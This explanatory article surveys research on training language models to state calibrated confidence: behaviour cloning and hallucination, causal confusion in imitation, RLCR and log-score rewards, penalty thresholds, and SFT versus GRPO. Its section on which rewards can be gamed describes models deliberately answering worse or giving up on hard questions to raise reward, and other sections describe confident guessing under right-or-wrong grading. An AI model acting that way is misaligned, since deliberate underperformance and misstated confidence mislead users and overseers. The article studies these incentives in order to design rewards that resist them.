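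Copying people's expressions of doubt can also make a model too cautious. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than people at arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7. If GPT-3 had expressed doubt exactly where people do, it would have been underconfident about security and overconfident about arithmetic.

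### Behaviour cloning and made-up answers

Training a model to reproduce the recorded behaviour of experts is called behaviour cloning. Leo Gao set out its effect on confidence in a 2021 forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. His main example is an assistant that can ask questions before it acts. A person with plenty of common sense rarely needs to ask about everyday matters. A model that clones this person asks just as rarely, although it knows less. It then has to act without information that the person had. If $h$ is the hidden information and $x$ the action, the model's distribution over actions is

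$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this distribution is equivalent to guessing a value of $h$ and then acting as confidently as someone who had observed it. Gao thinks the worst feature of this failure is that nothing in the output shows that the model guessed.

The hidden information can also be a person's own skill. Gao imagines an agent that can use a calculator for a small penalty. A person who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses it, so a clone with weaker arithmetic will use it too seldom, even though both see the same problem. He thinks reinforcement learning pushes against such errors because an overconfident or underconfident agent receives less reward. That is plausible for the calculator, since skipping it leads to wrong answers and lost reward, but less so for a written "95%" that doesn't affect the reward. The reward can also worsen calibration. In *Why Language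 Models Hallucinate*, a talk on theoretical work, Vempala argues that post-training encourages confident guessing when it penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Gao also warns that a model may learn to exploit flaws in the reward, and he suggests a penalty that would be small for corrections to confidence and large for all other changes to the model.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to factual questions in a 2023 lecture at Berkeley. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he pictured a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, which fine-tuning teaches it to use. If the fine-tuning data includes a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and "sci-fi" is in the graph, the model learns to answer from the graph. But if the data includes a question about the title of the Han Solo film and that title is missing from the graph, training on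 the correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to produce a title the graph doesn't contain. The people who write the data can't see the graph, so they can't avoid such questions. Schulman thought cloning could teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that the model needed reinforcement learning to learn when to express it.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out the argument at greater length and limited it to questions that the model must answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summaries or translations, where the answer is in the supplied text, or to fiction. When the model doesn't know an answer, training on that answer may only teach it one more fact, which is harmless. The danger is that the model generalises and learns to give an answer of the right kind whether or not it knows the correct one. Goldberg adds that training a model on another model's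 answers has the same flaw, because the two know different facts. The student model may learn to invent answers that only the teacher knew, and to decline questions that it could have answered but the teacher couldn't.

Goldberg calls the argument provable, but he gives no proof, and readers of his note raised good objections. One observed that fine-tuning all of a model's weights is much like more pretraining, which also includes facts the model doesn't yet know. That suggests fine-tuning on answers isn't a special cause of invention, though it may reinforce a habit that pretraining already created. Another reader cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which models with only supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than models that had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A third replied that this was true only of the largest model. In any case, the comparison is weak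 evidence about outcome feedback, because the reward was based on which answers people preferred, and people may prefer a convincing answer to a correct one.

### Two boxes and a copied choice

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) make the argument more precise in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who has been told where the prize is opens the correct box every time. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't mention that the expert was told.

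In half of the records, the expert opens box 1 and finds the prize, and in the other half, the expert opens box 2 and finds it. From these the model learns that each box is opened half the time and that an opened box always contains the prize. Both are correct predictions about the expert. When the model has to choose a box itself without being told where the prize is, it picks one at random, using the probabilities it learned, and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, though it will be right only half the time.

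Write $\theta$ for the box that holds the prize and $a$ for the box opened. The model's prediction after choosing box 1 is

$$P(\text{prize} \mid a{=}1) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a{=}1)\,P(\theta \mid a{=}1) = 1 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 0 = 1$$

The error is in $P(\theta \mid a{=}1)$. When the expert opens box 1, the choice is evidence about where the prize is. When the model opens it at random, the choice is evidence of nothing. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's own action as an intervention, which they write as $\text{do}(a)$, and leave the belief about $\theta$ where it was:

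$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(a{=}1)) = \sum_\theta P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a{=}1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is a harder problem for the first position than the student who says "certainly". The model has the lowest possible loss on its training records and is perfectly calibrated on them, so more records of the same kind would change nothing. Its confidence is still wrong by 0.5 as soon as it acts on its own.

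Seeing the result of an action doesn't always correct the mistake. In a second example, Ortega and colleagues simulate a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator that doesn't know which lever is best starts by giving each a 20% chance. If it pulls lever 3 and gets nothing, it should lower the chance that lever 3 is best to about 8%. But if it treats its own pull as the expert's, it raises that chance to 33%, because the expert would be six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it were the best, while a pull that pays nothing is only three times as likely from a bad lever.

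In one run of the simulation, the imitator pulled lever 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and collected five payouts, although lever 1 was the best. It also favoured a wrong lever in another of its three runs. When the researchers treated past pulls as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on lever 1. Three runs of each kind can illustrate the mechanism but are too few to show how common the error is.

Ortega and colleagues argue that language models are open to the same confusion because a model's own words become part of the text it continues. Once a model has written "certainly", the words that usually come next in its training text are those of a person who knew the answer. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure the effect in a trained language model.

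### When recorded tool use misleads

The same thing can happen when a model learns from recordings of tool use. Suppose an engineer who wrote a billing program gets a bug report, immediately opens the right file, changes one line and sees the tests pass. The engineer remembered where the relevant code was, but the recording shows only the actions. A model trained on many such recordings could learn that the first file opened contains the bug. Working alone, it may guess which file to open and then become confident that the bug is there, perhaps confident enough to change a correct line.

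The confusion arises only when a hidden cause, one missing from the record, guided the expert. If the engineer found the file by running a search, and the recording includes the search results, a model that sees similar results can choose for the same reason. Ortega and colleagues show that in this fully observed case, treating an action as evidence and treating it as an intervention give the same prediction. Even with a hidden cause, the error becomes small if later observations reveal enough about that cause. Examples are an error message that names the faulty file and the failed test in the median example, which showed both the output and the expected value. Recordings of work with informative tools are therefore safer to imitate than recordings of work from memory.

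Records of the learner's own attempts remove the hidden cause, because the learner chose without the expert's information. If the model opens boxes at random and trains on what it finds, half of its records contain a frog, and it learns that its choice leads to the prize half the time. The records have to include failures. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps only successful attempts, so it would discard every record with a frog. The remaining records would be indistinguishable from the expert's, and the model would again learn that an opened box always contains the prize. Training the model on its own writing without results doesn't help either. Ortega and colleagues note that a model that learns from a corpus full of its own text only confirms its existing errors.

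The remedy in *Shaking the foundations* for choosing actions is to let the learner act and then have the expert say what the right action would have been. The loss is the ordinary log loss on the expert's answer, while the attempt continues from the learner's action. The expert must therefore be available during training. Ortega and colleagues considered doing the same from recordings alone an open problem, because a recording doesn't show what would have happened after a different action. In more recent work on the same general idea, *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for on-policy distillation when the expert's feedback is noisy. In this method, a teacher model gives feedback on text that the student wrote.

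### Early experiments with a model's own graded answers

Lin and colleagues note that by 2020 researchers had trained a separate model to predict whether a question-answering system would be right. Two studies from 2022 used graded samples of a large language model's answers to train that same model to judge how likely it was to answer correctly. In one of them, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), short for "probability that I know". Before proposing any answer, each model estimated the chance that it would answer the question correctly.

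The researchers sampled 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question and graded them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict these labels. On the four differences, the method used the model's own answers, the outcomes were known, and the training scored confidence directly, but the loss was ordinary supervised prediction of a label.

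The researchers trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on trivia alone and another on four tasks: trivia, arithmetic, story completion (LAMBADA) and writing Python functions. Neither version was trained on GSM8K.

| Test | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
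| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On trivia the estimates were very well calibrated. On new tasks they often still separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't, but the numbers themselves were unreliable. In arithmetic, the version trained only on trivia ranked questions very well (0.928) but had a worse Brier score than on trivia. That version also gave uniformly low estimates on story completion and was mostly underconfident on GSM8K, where the version trained on four tasks was overconfident. What the model learned from graded answers on one kind of task thus partly transferred to identifying which questions were hard for it on other tasks, but transferred much less to estimating its success rate.

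The estimates also responded to new information, which is necessary for an agent that looks things up. A 52-billion-parameter model estimated an 18% chance that it could name the state whose rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, although the training had included no such articles.

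Kadavath and colleagues recognised that a model could do well on these tests by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different pretraining data, on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average estimate was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only it got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on A's. Each model therefore had some information specific to itself, but the gap was only about six percentage points.

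They also trained each model to predict the other's results. Model B predicted A's results as well as A did, with an AUROC of 0.863 for both. Model A was slightly worse than B at predicting B's results, at 0.846 against 0.872. These results weaken the strong form of the second position, because they suggest that a model can learn most of what it needs from a similar model's graded answers, and that having graded answers matters more than whose answers they are. However, the two models were close in ability and got many of the same questions right. If a weak model were trained on a strong model's results, those results would be a poor guide to its own.

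Kadavath and colleagues read confidence from an added output layer, while Lin and colleagues taught GPT-3 to write its confidence in words or numbers. They collected its answers to about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems and labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. If GPT-3 solved 61% of one type of subtraction problem, every answer of that type got the target "61%", whether it was right or wrong. This is plain SFT on the model's own behaviour, with outcomes averaged over groups. The labels are rough, and the researchers acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplication problems wrong.

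GPT-3's written confidence was then tested on two new sets of problems. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, it had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for the probability of GPT-3's answer tokens and 0.341 for a constant confidence chosen on the training set. On multiplication and division, the written confidence scored 0.155, about the same as the constant (0.153) and worse than the token probabilities (0.104). The model was underconfident on the questions with several correct answers, where its median accuracy was 65%, up from 21% on the training problems.

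GPT-3 may have needed little new information to do this. When Lin and colleagues put 50 labelled examples in the prompt without training the model, its calibration came close to that of the fine-tuned version. They took this as tentative evidence that GPT-3 already had features related to its chance of being right from pretraining, and that it learned from the examples how to express them. If so, each position would be partly right, because GPT-3 got much of the information from static text but used graded answers to link it to a written number.

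R-Tuning, a later method published in 2024, used "I don't know" as the target answer for questions a model couldn't answer. Because the labels depend on which questions a particular model can answer, they have to be made again for each model. This kind of training can also make a model decline questions it could have answered.

These experiments are out of date as evidence about current systems. The models answered mostly short questions, without tools or long reasoning. Lin and colleagues called their supervised method less principled than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, and chose it because it was easier to use through OpenAI's interface. Damani and colleagues have since trained models with a reward based on such a rule. The question behind the early experiments is still open, however. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses one prompt to ask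 a model a question and a separate one to ask whether it knows the answer, in English, Chinese and Korean.

### A recorded result is also training data

The best reply to the second position is to accept nearly all of it but reject the conclusion Schulman and Goldberg drew about reinforcement learning. Once someone has graded a model's answers and saved the grades, they form a fixed dataset that supervised learning can use. Kadavath et al. and Lin et al. both did this. Training the model with ordinary log loss to predict the results of its own choices also removes the two-box error.

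Part of the disagreement is over what counts as reinforcement learning. Goldberg includes any method with an external scoring function, however the training works. Grading 30 sampled answers and training on the labels arguably fits that definition, and his claim that supervised learning can't be enough then means only that someone has to check the model's own answers. Under the usual, narrower definition, his argument doesn't show that reinforcement learning is necessary.

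Supervised learning even has an advantage in teaching a model to abstain. Goldberg points out that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already produces, and a model may never write "I don't know" on its own. He suggests first teaching the phrase with supervised examples, then using a reward that is high for right answers, fairly low for abstaining and strongly negative for errors. He also warns that either kind of training may make a model abstain too often.

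One practical advantage of reinforcement learning is that it grades new attempts as the model changes. Suppose a developer records that a model answers 40% of one kind of question correctly and trains it to express 40% confidence on such questions. If further training raises its accuracy to 60%, the saved labels make it underconfident by 20 points. The developer can fix this by sampling and grading new answers and repeating the supervised training, so the labels must be recent but don't have to come from reinforcement learning.

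## The case that stated confidence must itself be scored

The third position holds that grading a model's attempts isn't enough to teach it to state accurate confidence, and that the reward must also depend on the confidence it states. Training that rewards only correct answers already supplies much of what the second position requires, since the model makes its own attempts and a checker marks each one right or wrong. But the reward for a given answer is the same whatever confidence the model states.

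### What a correctness-only reward pays for

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly. It earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its average reward is 0.7. That average is the same whether it writes "70%", "99%" or "5%" beside the answer. With success probability $p$ and stated confidence $q$, the expected reward is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0 = p$$

and $q$ doesn't appear. An honest number costs the model nothing, but neither does any other number, so the reward leaves bad habits uncorrected.

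Answering "I don't know" earns 0, the same as an error, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average. A model that picks a random date for a stranger's birthday is right about once in 365 tries, for an average reward of 0.003. In a 2025 paper with the same title as his talk, Vempala, Kalai and two colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer. The proof makes no assumption about how the model works, so it covers models that can search the web, which still score higher on average by guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

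The same incentive applies when developers compare finished models. Vempala and his co-authors reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine of them, including SWE-bench, which tests software patches, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". If two models are equally capable and only one answers "I don't know" when uncertain, the other will get the higher score.

### Subtracting the squared error

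Damani and colleagues call their alternative RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence. With $a = 1$ for a right answer and $a = 0$ for a wrong one,

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 0.2, the figures are 0.36 and −0.04. The expected reward is

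$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; 2pq - q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The term $(q-p)^2$ is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when $q = p$. The other term, $p^2$, rises with the chance of being right. A model with a 70% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.49 if it says 70%, 0.45 if it says 50% and 0.40 if it claims certainty. An alternative answer with a 40% chance of being right would have an expected score of at most 0.16, so the model does best to give its better answer and accurately state the chance that it is right.

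Damani and colleagues state this as a theorem with two parts, one for calibration and one for correctness. The correctness part is needed because expected squared error is lowest when the outcome is certain, and a model can always make failure certain by writing nonsense. Nonsense with a confidence of 0 gets a perfect Brier score, whereas an answer with an honest confidence of 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21. The extra point for a right answer removes the incentive to write nonsense.

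RLCR doesn't reward abstention, however. "I don't know" with a confidence of 0 receives a reward of 0, while a guess with a calibrated confidence of 10% receives 0.01 on average. A model that maximised this reward would attempt every question and state low confidence in its weak guesses, and the user would have to decide which answers to ignore.

Averaged over a set of questions, the reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score. In the earlier example of ten questions with six right answers, always saying 95% gives a reward of 0.24 per question, always saying 60% gives 0.36, and splitting the answers into 80% and 40% groups gives 0.40. The reward is higher for a forecaster who can tell stronger answers from weaker ones, but most of the improvement over always saying 95% comes from lowering every stated confidence to the base rate of 60%, which requires no knowledge of individual answers.

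Under GRPO, scoring confidence also lets a model learn from tasks it fails on every attempt. A correctness-only reward provides no training signal in that case, but RLCR penalises a wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence more than one given with 0.2, so the model is trained to state lower confidence. Damani and colleagues also left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation because they thought removing it might help with extreme miscalibration. The division gives every group a similar spread of advantages, so a group with trivial differences in confidence counts about as much as one with gross errors.

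Moving from correctness-only reward to RLCR changes only the last of the four differences between training on static text and training on traces, which is whether confidence is scored. Damani and colleagues' comparison of the two rewards nearly isolates this change. On HotpotQA, the ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 without it, at similar accuracy. But the prompts also differed, because the RLCR model had to analyze its uncertainty in writing before giving a number.

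### Why the log score needs a limit

The logarithmic score is also proper, so it might seem a natural replacement for the squared error. A right answer would then earn $1 + \ln q$ and a wrong one $\ln(1-q)$. The best number to state is still $q = p$, and the expected reward for stating it is

$$p + p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.5$, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets $\ln 1 = 0$, so the model would do better to write nonsense. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts the break-even point at a success probability of about 0.648. Below that, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

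The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt with an accurately stated confidence.

| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| RLCR | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Minus the squared error, no correctness term | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
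| Correctness plus log score | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0 under all five rewards, so a negative entry means that a model would score higher on that question by giving up.

Damani and colleagues trace the problem to the size of the score's penalties. Write $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ for the penalties on a right and a wrong answer at confidence $p$, and $\lambda$ for the bonus for being right. As an honest model's chance of success rises, its expected reward changes at the rate

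$$\lambda - \left[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\right]$$

With the squared error, the bracket equals $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just large enough. Doubling the squared error without raising the bonus breaks the guarantee, as the third row shows. With the log score, the bracket is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite bonus is large enough for every question. Any proper score with a bounded bracket works if the bonus is large enough.

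A developer who prefers the log score can still use it safely by scaling it down and barring extreme confidences. Tan and colleagues multiply it by $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19. The expected reward for an honest attempt then falls as the chance of success rises only when that chance is below 1/203, which is less than the lowest confidence their models can state, 1/202. Some models trained on rewards with this flaw gave up on questions, while others didn't.

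### Stating the penalty in advance

Vempala and his co-authors propose a remedy that doesn't require the model to write a number. The instructions for each question would name a threshold $t$ and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

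which is positive exactly when $p > t$. A threshold of 0.5 makes the penalty 1 point, and 0.9 makes it 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) A model with a 70% chance of being right expects 0.4 points from answering at the first threshold and −2 at the second, so it should answer in one case and abstain in the other. A threshold of 0 restores ordinary grading.

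Some school examinations have long worked this way, including older versions of the American SAT. Unlike most earlier work on language models, the proposal makes the penalty public. If the penalty is hidden, a model's ranking depends partly on whether its level of caution happens to suit the penalty. If the penalty is public, the best policy at every threshold is to answer when confidence exceeds $t$ and abstain otherwise. Vempala and his co-authors call this behavioural calibration, and an auditor can test for it by varying $t$ and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. The researchers want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt the rule, because separate tests for hallucination would have little influence while the main benchmarks kept rewarding guesses.

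The rule has a weakness as a training reward when the threshold $t$ is fixed, because it depends only on whether the model's confidence is above or below $t$. At $t = 0.5$, a model loses no reward by treating 55% and 95% confidence alike. Damani and colleagues make the same objection to giving a fixed reward for "I don't know", and add that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them and so stop improving.

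Varying the threshold during training should in principle fix this. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew a new threshold between 0 and 1 for each training question, stated it in the prompt and applied the rule. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The stated threshold had little effect on the model's behavior. The model abstained too often even at $t = 0$, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and it still gave wrong answers at $t = 1$.

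Wu and colleagues blame a noisy training signal. Large penalties may also have contributed, since the penalty for an error is 99 points at a threshold of 0.99 and infinite when averaged over all thresholds between 0 and 1. The experiment was preliminary and used one small model, so it is weak evidence against the approach in general.

### From penalties to a Brier-type reward

Wu and colleagues then had the model write a confidence and averaged the reward over all the thresholds. This turns out to give RLCR's reward. The derivation is easiest after multiplying the penalty rule by $1 - t$, which removes the enormous penalties and leaves the decision at each threshold unchanged. A right answer now earns $1 - t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0. The expected reward for answering is

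$$p(1-t) - (1-p)\,t = p - t$$

so answering still pays exactly when $p > t$.

The model no longer sees a threshold. It always writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and the reward procedure works out what would have happened at each threshold if the answer had counted only when $q$ was above $t$. Thresholds above $q$ contribute nothing. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$\text{right: } \int_0^q (1-t)\,dt = q - \frac{q^2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^q t\,dt = -\frac{q^2}{2}$$

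Doubling both results gives the rewards RLCR uses: $2q - q^2 = 1 - (1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one.

The derivation gives the squared error a practical meaning. Imagine many users, each with a different tolerance for error, who accept an answer only if the stated confidence exceeds their own threshold. When a model with a 70% chance of being right claims certainty, users with thresholds between 0.7 and 1 accept an answer that they should have rejected. Their losses add up to

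$$2\int_{0.7}^{1}(t - 0.7)\,dt = 0.09$$

which is the difference between 0.49 and 0.40 in the earlier example. If the model had said 50%, users with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7 would have rejected an answer worth accepting, at a total cost of 0.04.

This average weights all thresholds equally. Choosing different weights, according to which users' mistakes matter most, produces other scoring rules. Wu and colleagues also try weights concentrated near 0 and 1, for users who want every guess and users who want almost no errors. These give a form of the log score, cut off at both ends to keep it finite. Averaging the original penalties without first multiplying by $1-t$ gives a reward of $q$ for a right answer and $q + \ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. This reward penalizes confident errors much more than RLCR does. A model with a 70% chance of being right that claims 99% would earn −0.39 on average,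 compared with +0.41 under RLCR.

### Which rewards can be gamed

Tan and colleagues generalise these results to any reward that gives $f(q)$ for a right answer and $g(q)$ for a wrong one. They say a reward can be hacked if a model can get a higher reward by deliberately answering worse and lowering its stated confidence to match. For a reward to be impossible to hack, stating the true probability must be optimal, and an honest model's expected reward must not fall as its chance of success rises.

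Checking the second condition takes one comparison. An honest model expects $p f(p) + (1-p)g(p)$, and this changes with $p$ at the rate

$$f(p) - g(p) + \left[p f'(p) + (1-p) g'(p)\right]$$

The bracket is zero because $q = p$ is the best report, which leaves $f(p) - g(p)$. Tan and colleagues show that whenever honest reporting is optimal, $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as the stated confidence increases. The difference $f - g$ is therefore smallest at zero confidence, so the reward is safe if a right answer stated with zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one.

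| Reward | Right answer at q = 0 | Wrong answer at q = 0 | Slightly worse answers pay more when p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | Never |
| RLCR | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Original penalties, averaged | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | −1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Minus the squared error, no correctness term | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correctness plus log score | −∞ | 0 | 0.27 |

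For the log score, the value in the last column is 0.27 and the break-even point is 0.65. When accuracy is below 0.27, even a slight drop in accuracy raises the expected reward. Between 0.27 and 0.65, a slight drop lowers the expected reward, but giving up completely raises it. These incentives apply only to hard questions, so a model could give up on those while improving on easy ones. Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy might then rise during training and hide the problem.

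Correctness-only reward passes the test because it ignores the stated number, so the model can't raise its reward by misreporting its confidence. Tan and colleagues class it as weakly non-hackable, since every number, including the true probability, earns the same expected reward. RLCR is strictly non-hackable, because only the true probability earns the highest expected reward. If the model can write only whole percentages, the best choice is one of the two nearest the true probability.

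They also prove that the weakly non-hackable rewards are exactly the weighted averages of the penalty rules from Vempala and his co-authors, plus a fixed amount for each outcome that is at least as large for right answers as for wrong ones. Correctness-only reward is the extreme case, with a fixed amount and no weight on any penalty rule. Xuan and colleagues (2026) use a fixed amount of this kind in their margin-separated reward for tool-using agents. The theorem assumes that rewards vary smoothly with confidence and that each answer is either wholly right or wholly wrong, so it doesn't cover partial credit.

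Two rewards can both make honesty optimal but differ in how heavily they penalize overstated and understated confidence. RLCR penalizes both equally when they are off by the same amount. If the true probability is 0.5, saying either 0.8 or 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.09. Under the average of the original penalties, saying 0.8 lowers it by 0.16 and saying 0.2 lowers it by 0.06. A model that can't estimate its chances precisely would therefore do better under this second reward to err on the low side. Tan and colleagues also construct rewards that penalize understatement more.

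### Whose verdict, and which confidence

The probability in these theorems needs interpretation because an answer is already right or wrong once the model has written it. Damani and colleagues say that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about the outcome. For a model in training, the best confidence to state is roughly its success rate across all the attempts it can't tell apart.

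RLCR counts an answer as correct if the grader accepts it. Suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct, and the test suite passes all of those along with a tenth of the faulty ones. The pass rate is then 64%. If the model can't tell its correct programs from its faulty ones, it gets the highest average reward by stating 64% confidence, which overstates how often its programs work.

The theorems also describe only the behaviour that scores best, and training may not reach it. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with stated thresholds, the rule made honest abstention optimal, but the model still didn't learn it.

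Correctness-only training can score an estimate of confidence even when it doesn't score the number the model writes. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward an attempt will receive. The critic learns by minimising squared error, so when the reward is 1 or 0, its prediction estimates the chance of success and its loss is the Brier score. In other experiments, Wu and colleagues read the critic's output at the end of each answer and found it a strong baseline for confidence. GRPO has no critic, so using it with a correctness-only reward leaves all confidence estimates unscored.

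## Does rewarding only correct answers make models overconfident?

If the reward doesn't depend on the confidence a model states, the number it writes could rise, fall or stay the same, so it isn't obvious that the model would become overconfident. Token probabilities are different because the reward depends on which answer the model samples from them.

Suppose a model faces many two-option questions that it can't tell apart, and option A is right in 70% of them. If the model picks A with probability $s$, its expected reward is

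$$0.7s + 0.3(1-s) = 0.3 + 0.4s$$

which is highest at $s = 1$. A model that maximised this reward would always pick A, with a token probability of 1 and an accuracy of 70%. Under the SFT loss, the best value of $s$ is 0.7. Correctness-only reward should therefore make the answer's probability overconfident, and SFT should not, even when both use the same labels. Agreement among samples would also become overconfident, since a model that always picks A always agrees with itself.

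We would expect this from the argument for log loss, and it is evidence against the view that a model's own graded attempts are enough. In practice, training stops well short of the maximum.

### SFT and GRPO on the same 500 questions

Yaldiz and colleagues compared SFT and GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, or from OpenAI Moderation, a set of messages to classify as safe or unsafe. With SFT, the model learned to give the correct option directly. With GRPO, it wrote out its reasoning first and received a reward of 1 for a correct option and 0 for anything else. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the answer token. They also tested the models on two datasets not used in training, OpenBookQA (science questions) and XSTest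 (more safety classification).

The table gives accuracy and then ECE for the 8-billion-parameter model, both in percentage points.

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5 / 16.8 | 81.3 / 6.0 | 83.8 / 14.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 91.6 / 7.2 | 91.8 / 4.3 | 94.4 / 4.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 |
| XSTest | 83.6 / 15.5 | 86.8 / 6.8 | 86.2 / 13.5 |

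SFT gave the lowest ECE for every model on every test, including the two tests outside its training data. GRPO gave the highest accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. It also lowered ECE in all 12, which seems at odds with the paper's claim that this kind of training produces extremely overconfident models.

ECE improved because the models became more accurate. On CommonsenseQA, the 8-billion-parameter model became 3.3 points more accurate under GRPO, but its ECE fell by only 2.0 points. If the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy in every bin, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which rose from about 97.3% to 98.6%. The same sum rose in 11 of the 12 combinations. The models were already overconfident before GRPO, which made them slightly more confident as well as more accurate. Yaldiz and colleagues also attribute most of the fall in ECE to higher accuracy,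 and their histograms of confidence look almost the same before and after GRPO, with most values near 1.

### An answer token that copies the reasoning

To find out why GRPO left confidence so high, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each training question from the models before training. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, the answer token had a probability above 0.99, whether or not the answer was right. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces, so GRPO had almost no moderately confident responses to reinforce.

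They then tested where this certainty came from. When a model had answered a question with near-total confidence, they replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different question that led to a different option. The model switched to the new option in 92% to 100% of cases, and the answer token again had a probability close to 1. The model was evidently copying the conclusion of the preceding reasoning. A probability of 0.99 for B therefore means the reasoning clearly points to B, not that B is very likely to be correct.

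This diagnosis also weakens the comparison with SFT. After SFT, the model answers at once, so the probability of its answer token reflects how it divides its belief among the options. When a model reasons first, most of that division happens before it writes the answer. For example, its reasoning might lead to A in seven attempts out of ten and to B in the other three, and it might then write the letter with a probability of 0.99 each time. Its token confidence is 0.99, but its agreement among samples is 0.7. If A is right 70% of the time on such questions, agreement is well calibrated while the token probability is overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues didn't measure agreement, so we can't tell from their results whether GRPO removed the models' uncertainty or left it in the reasoning, where the token probability doesn't capture it.

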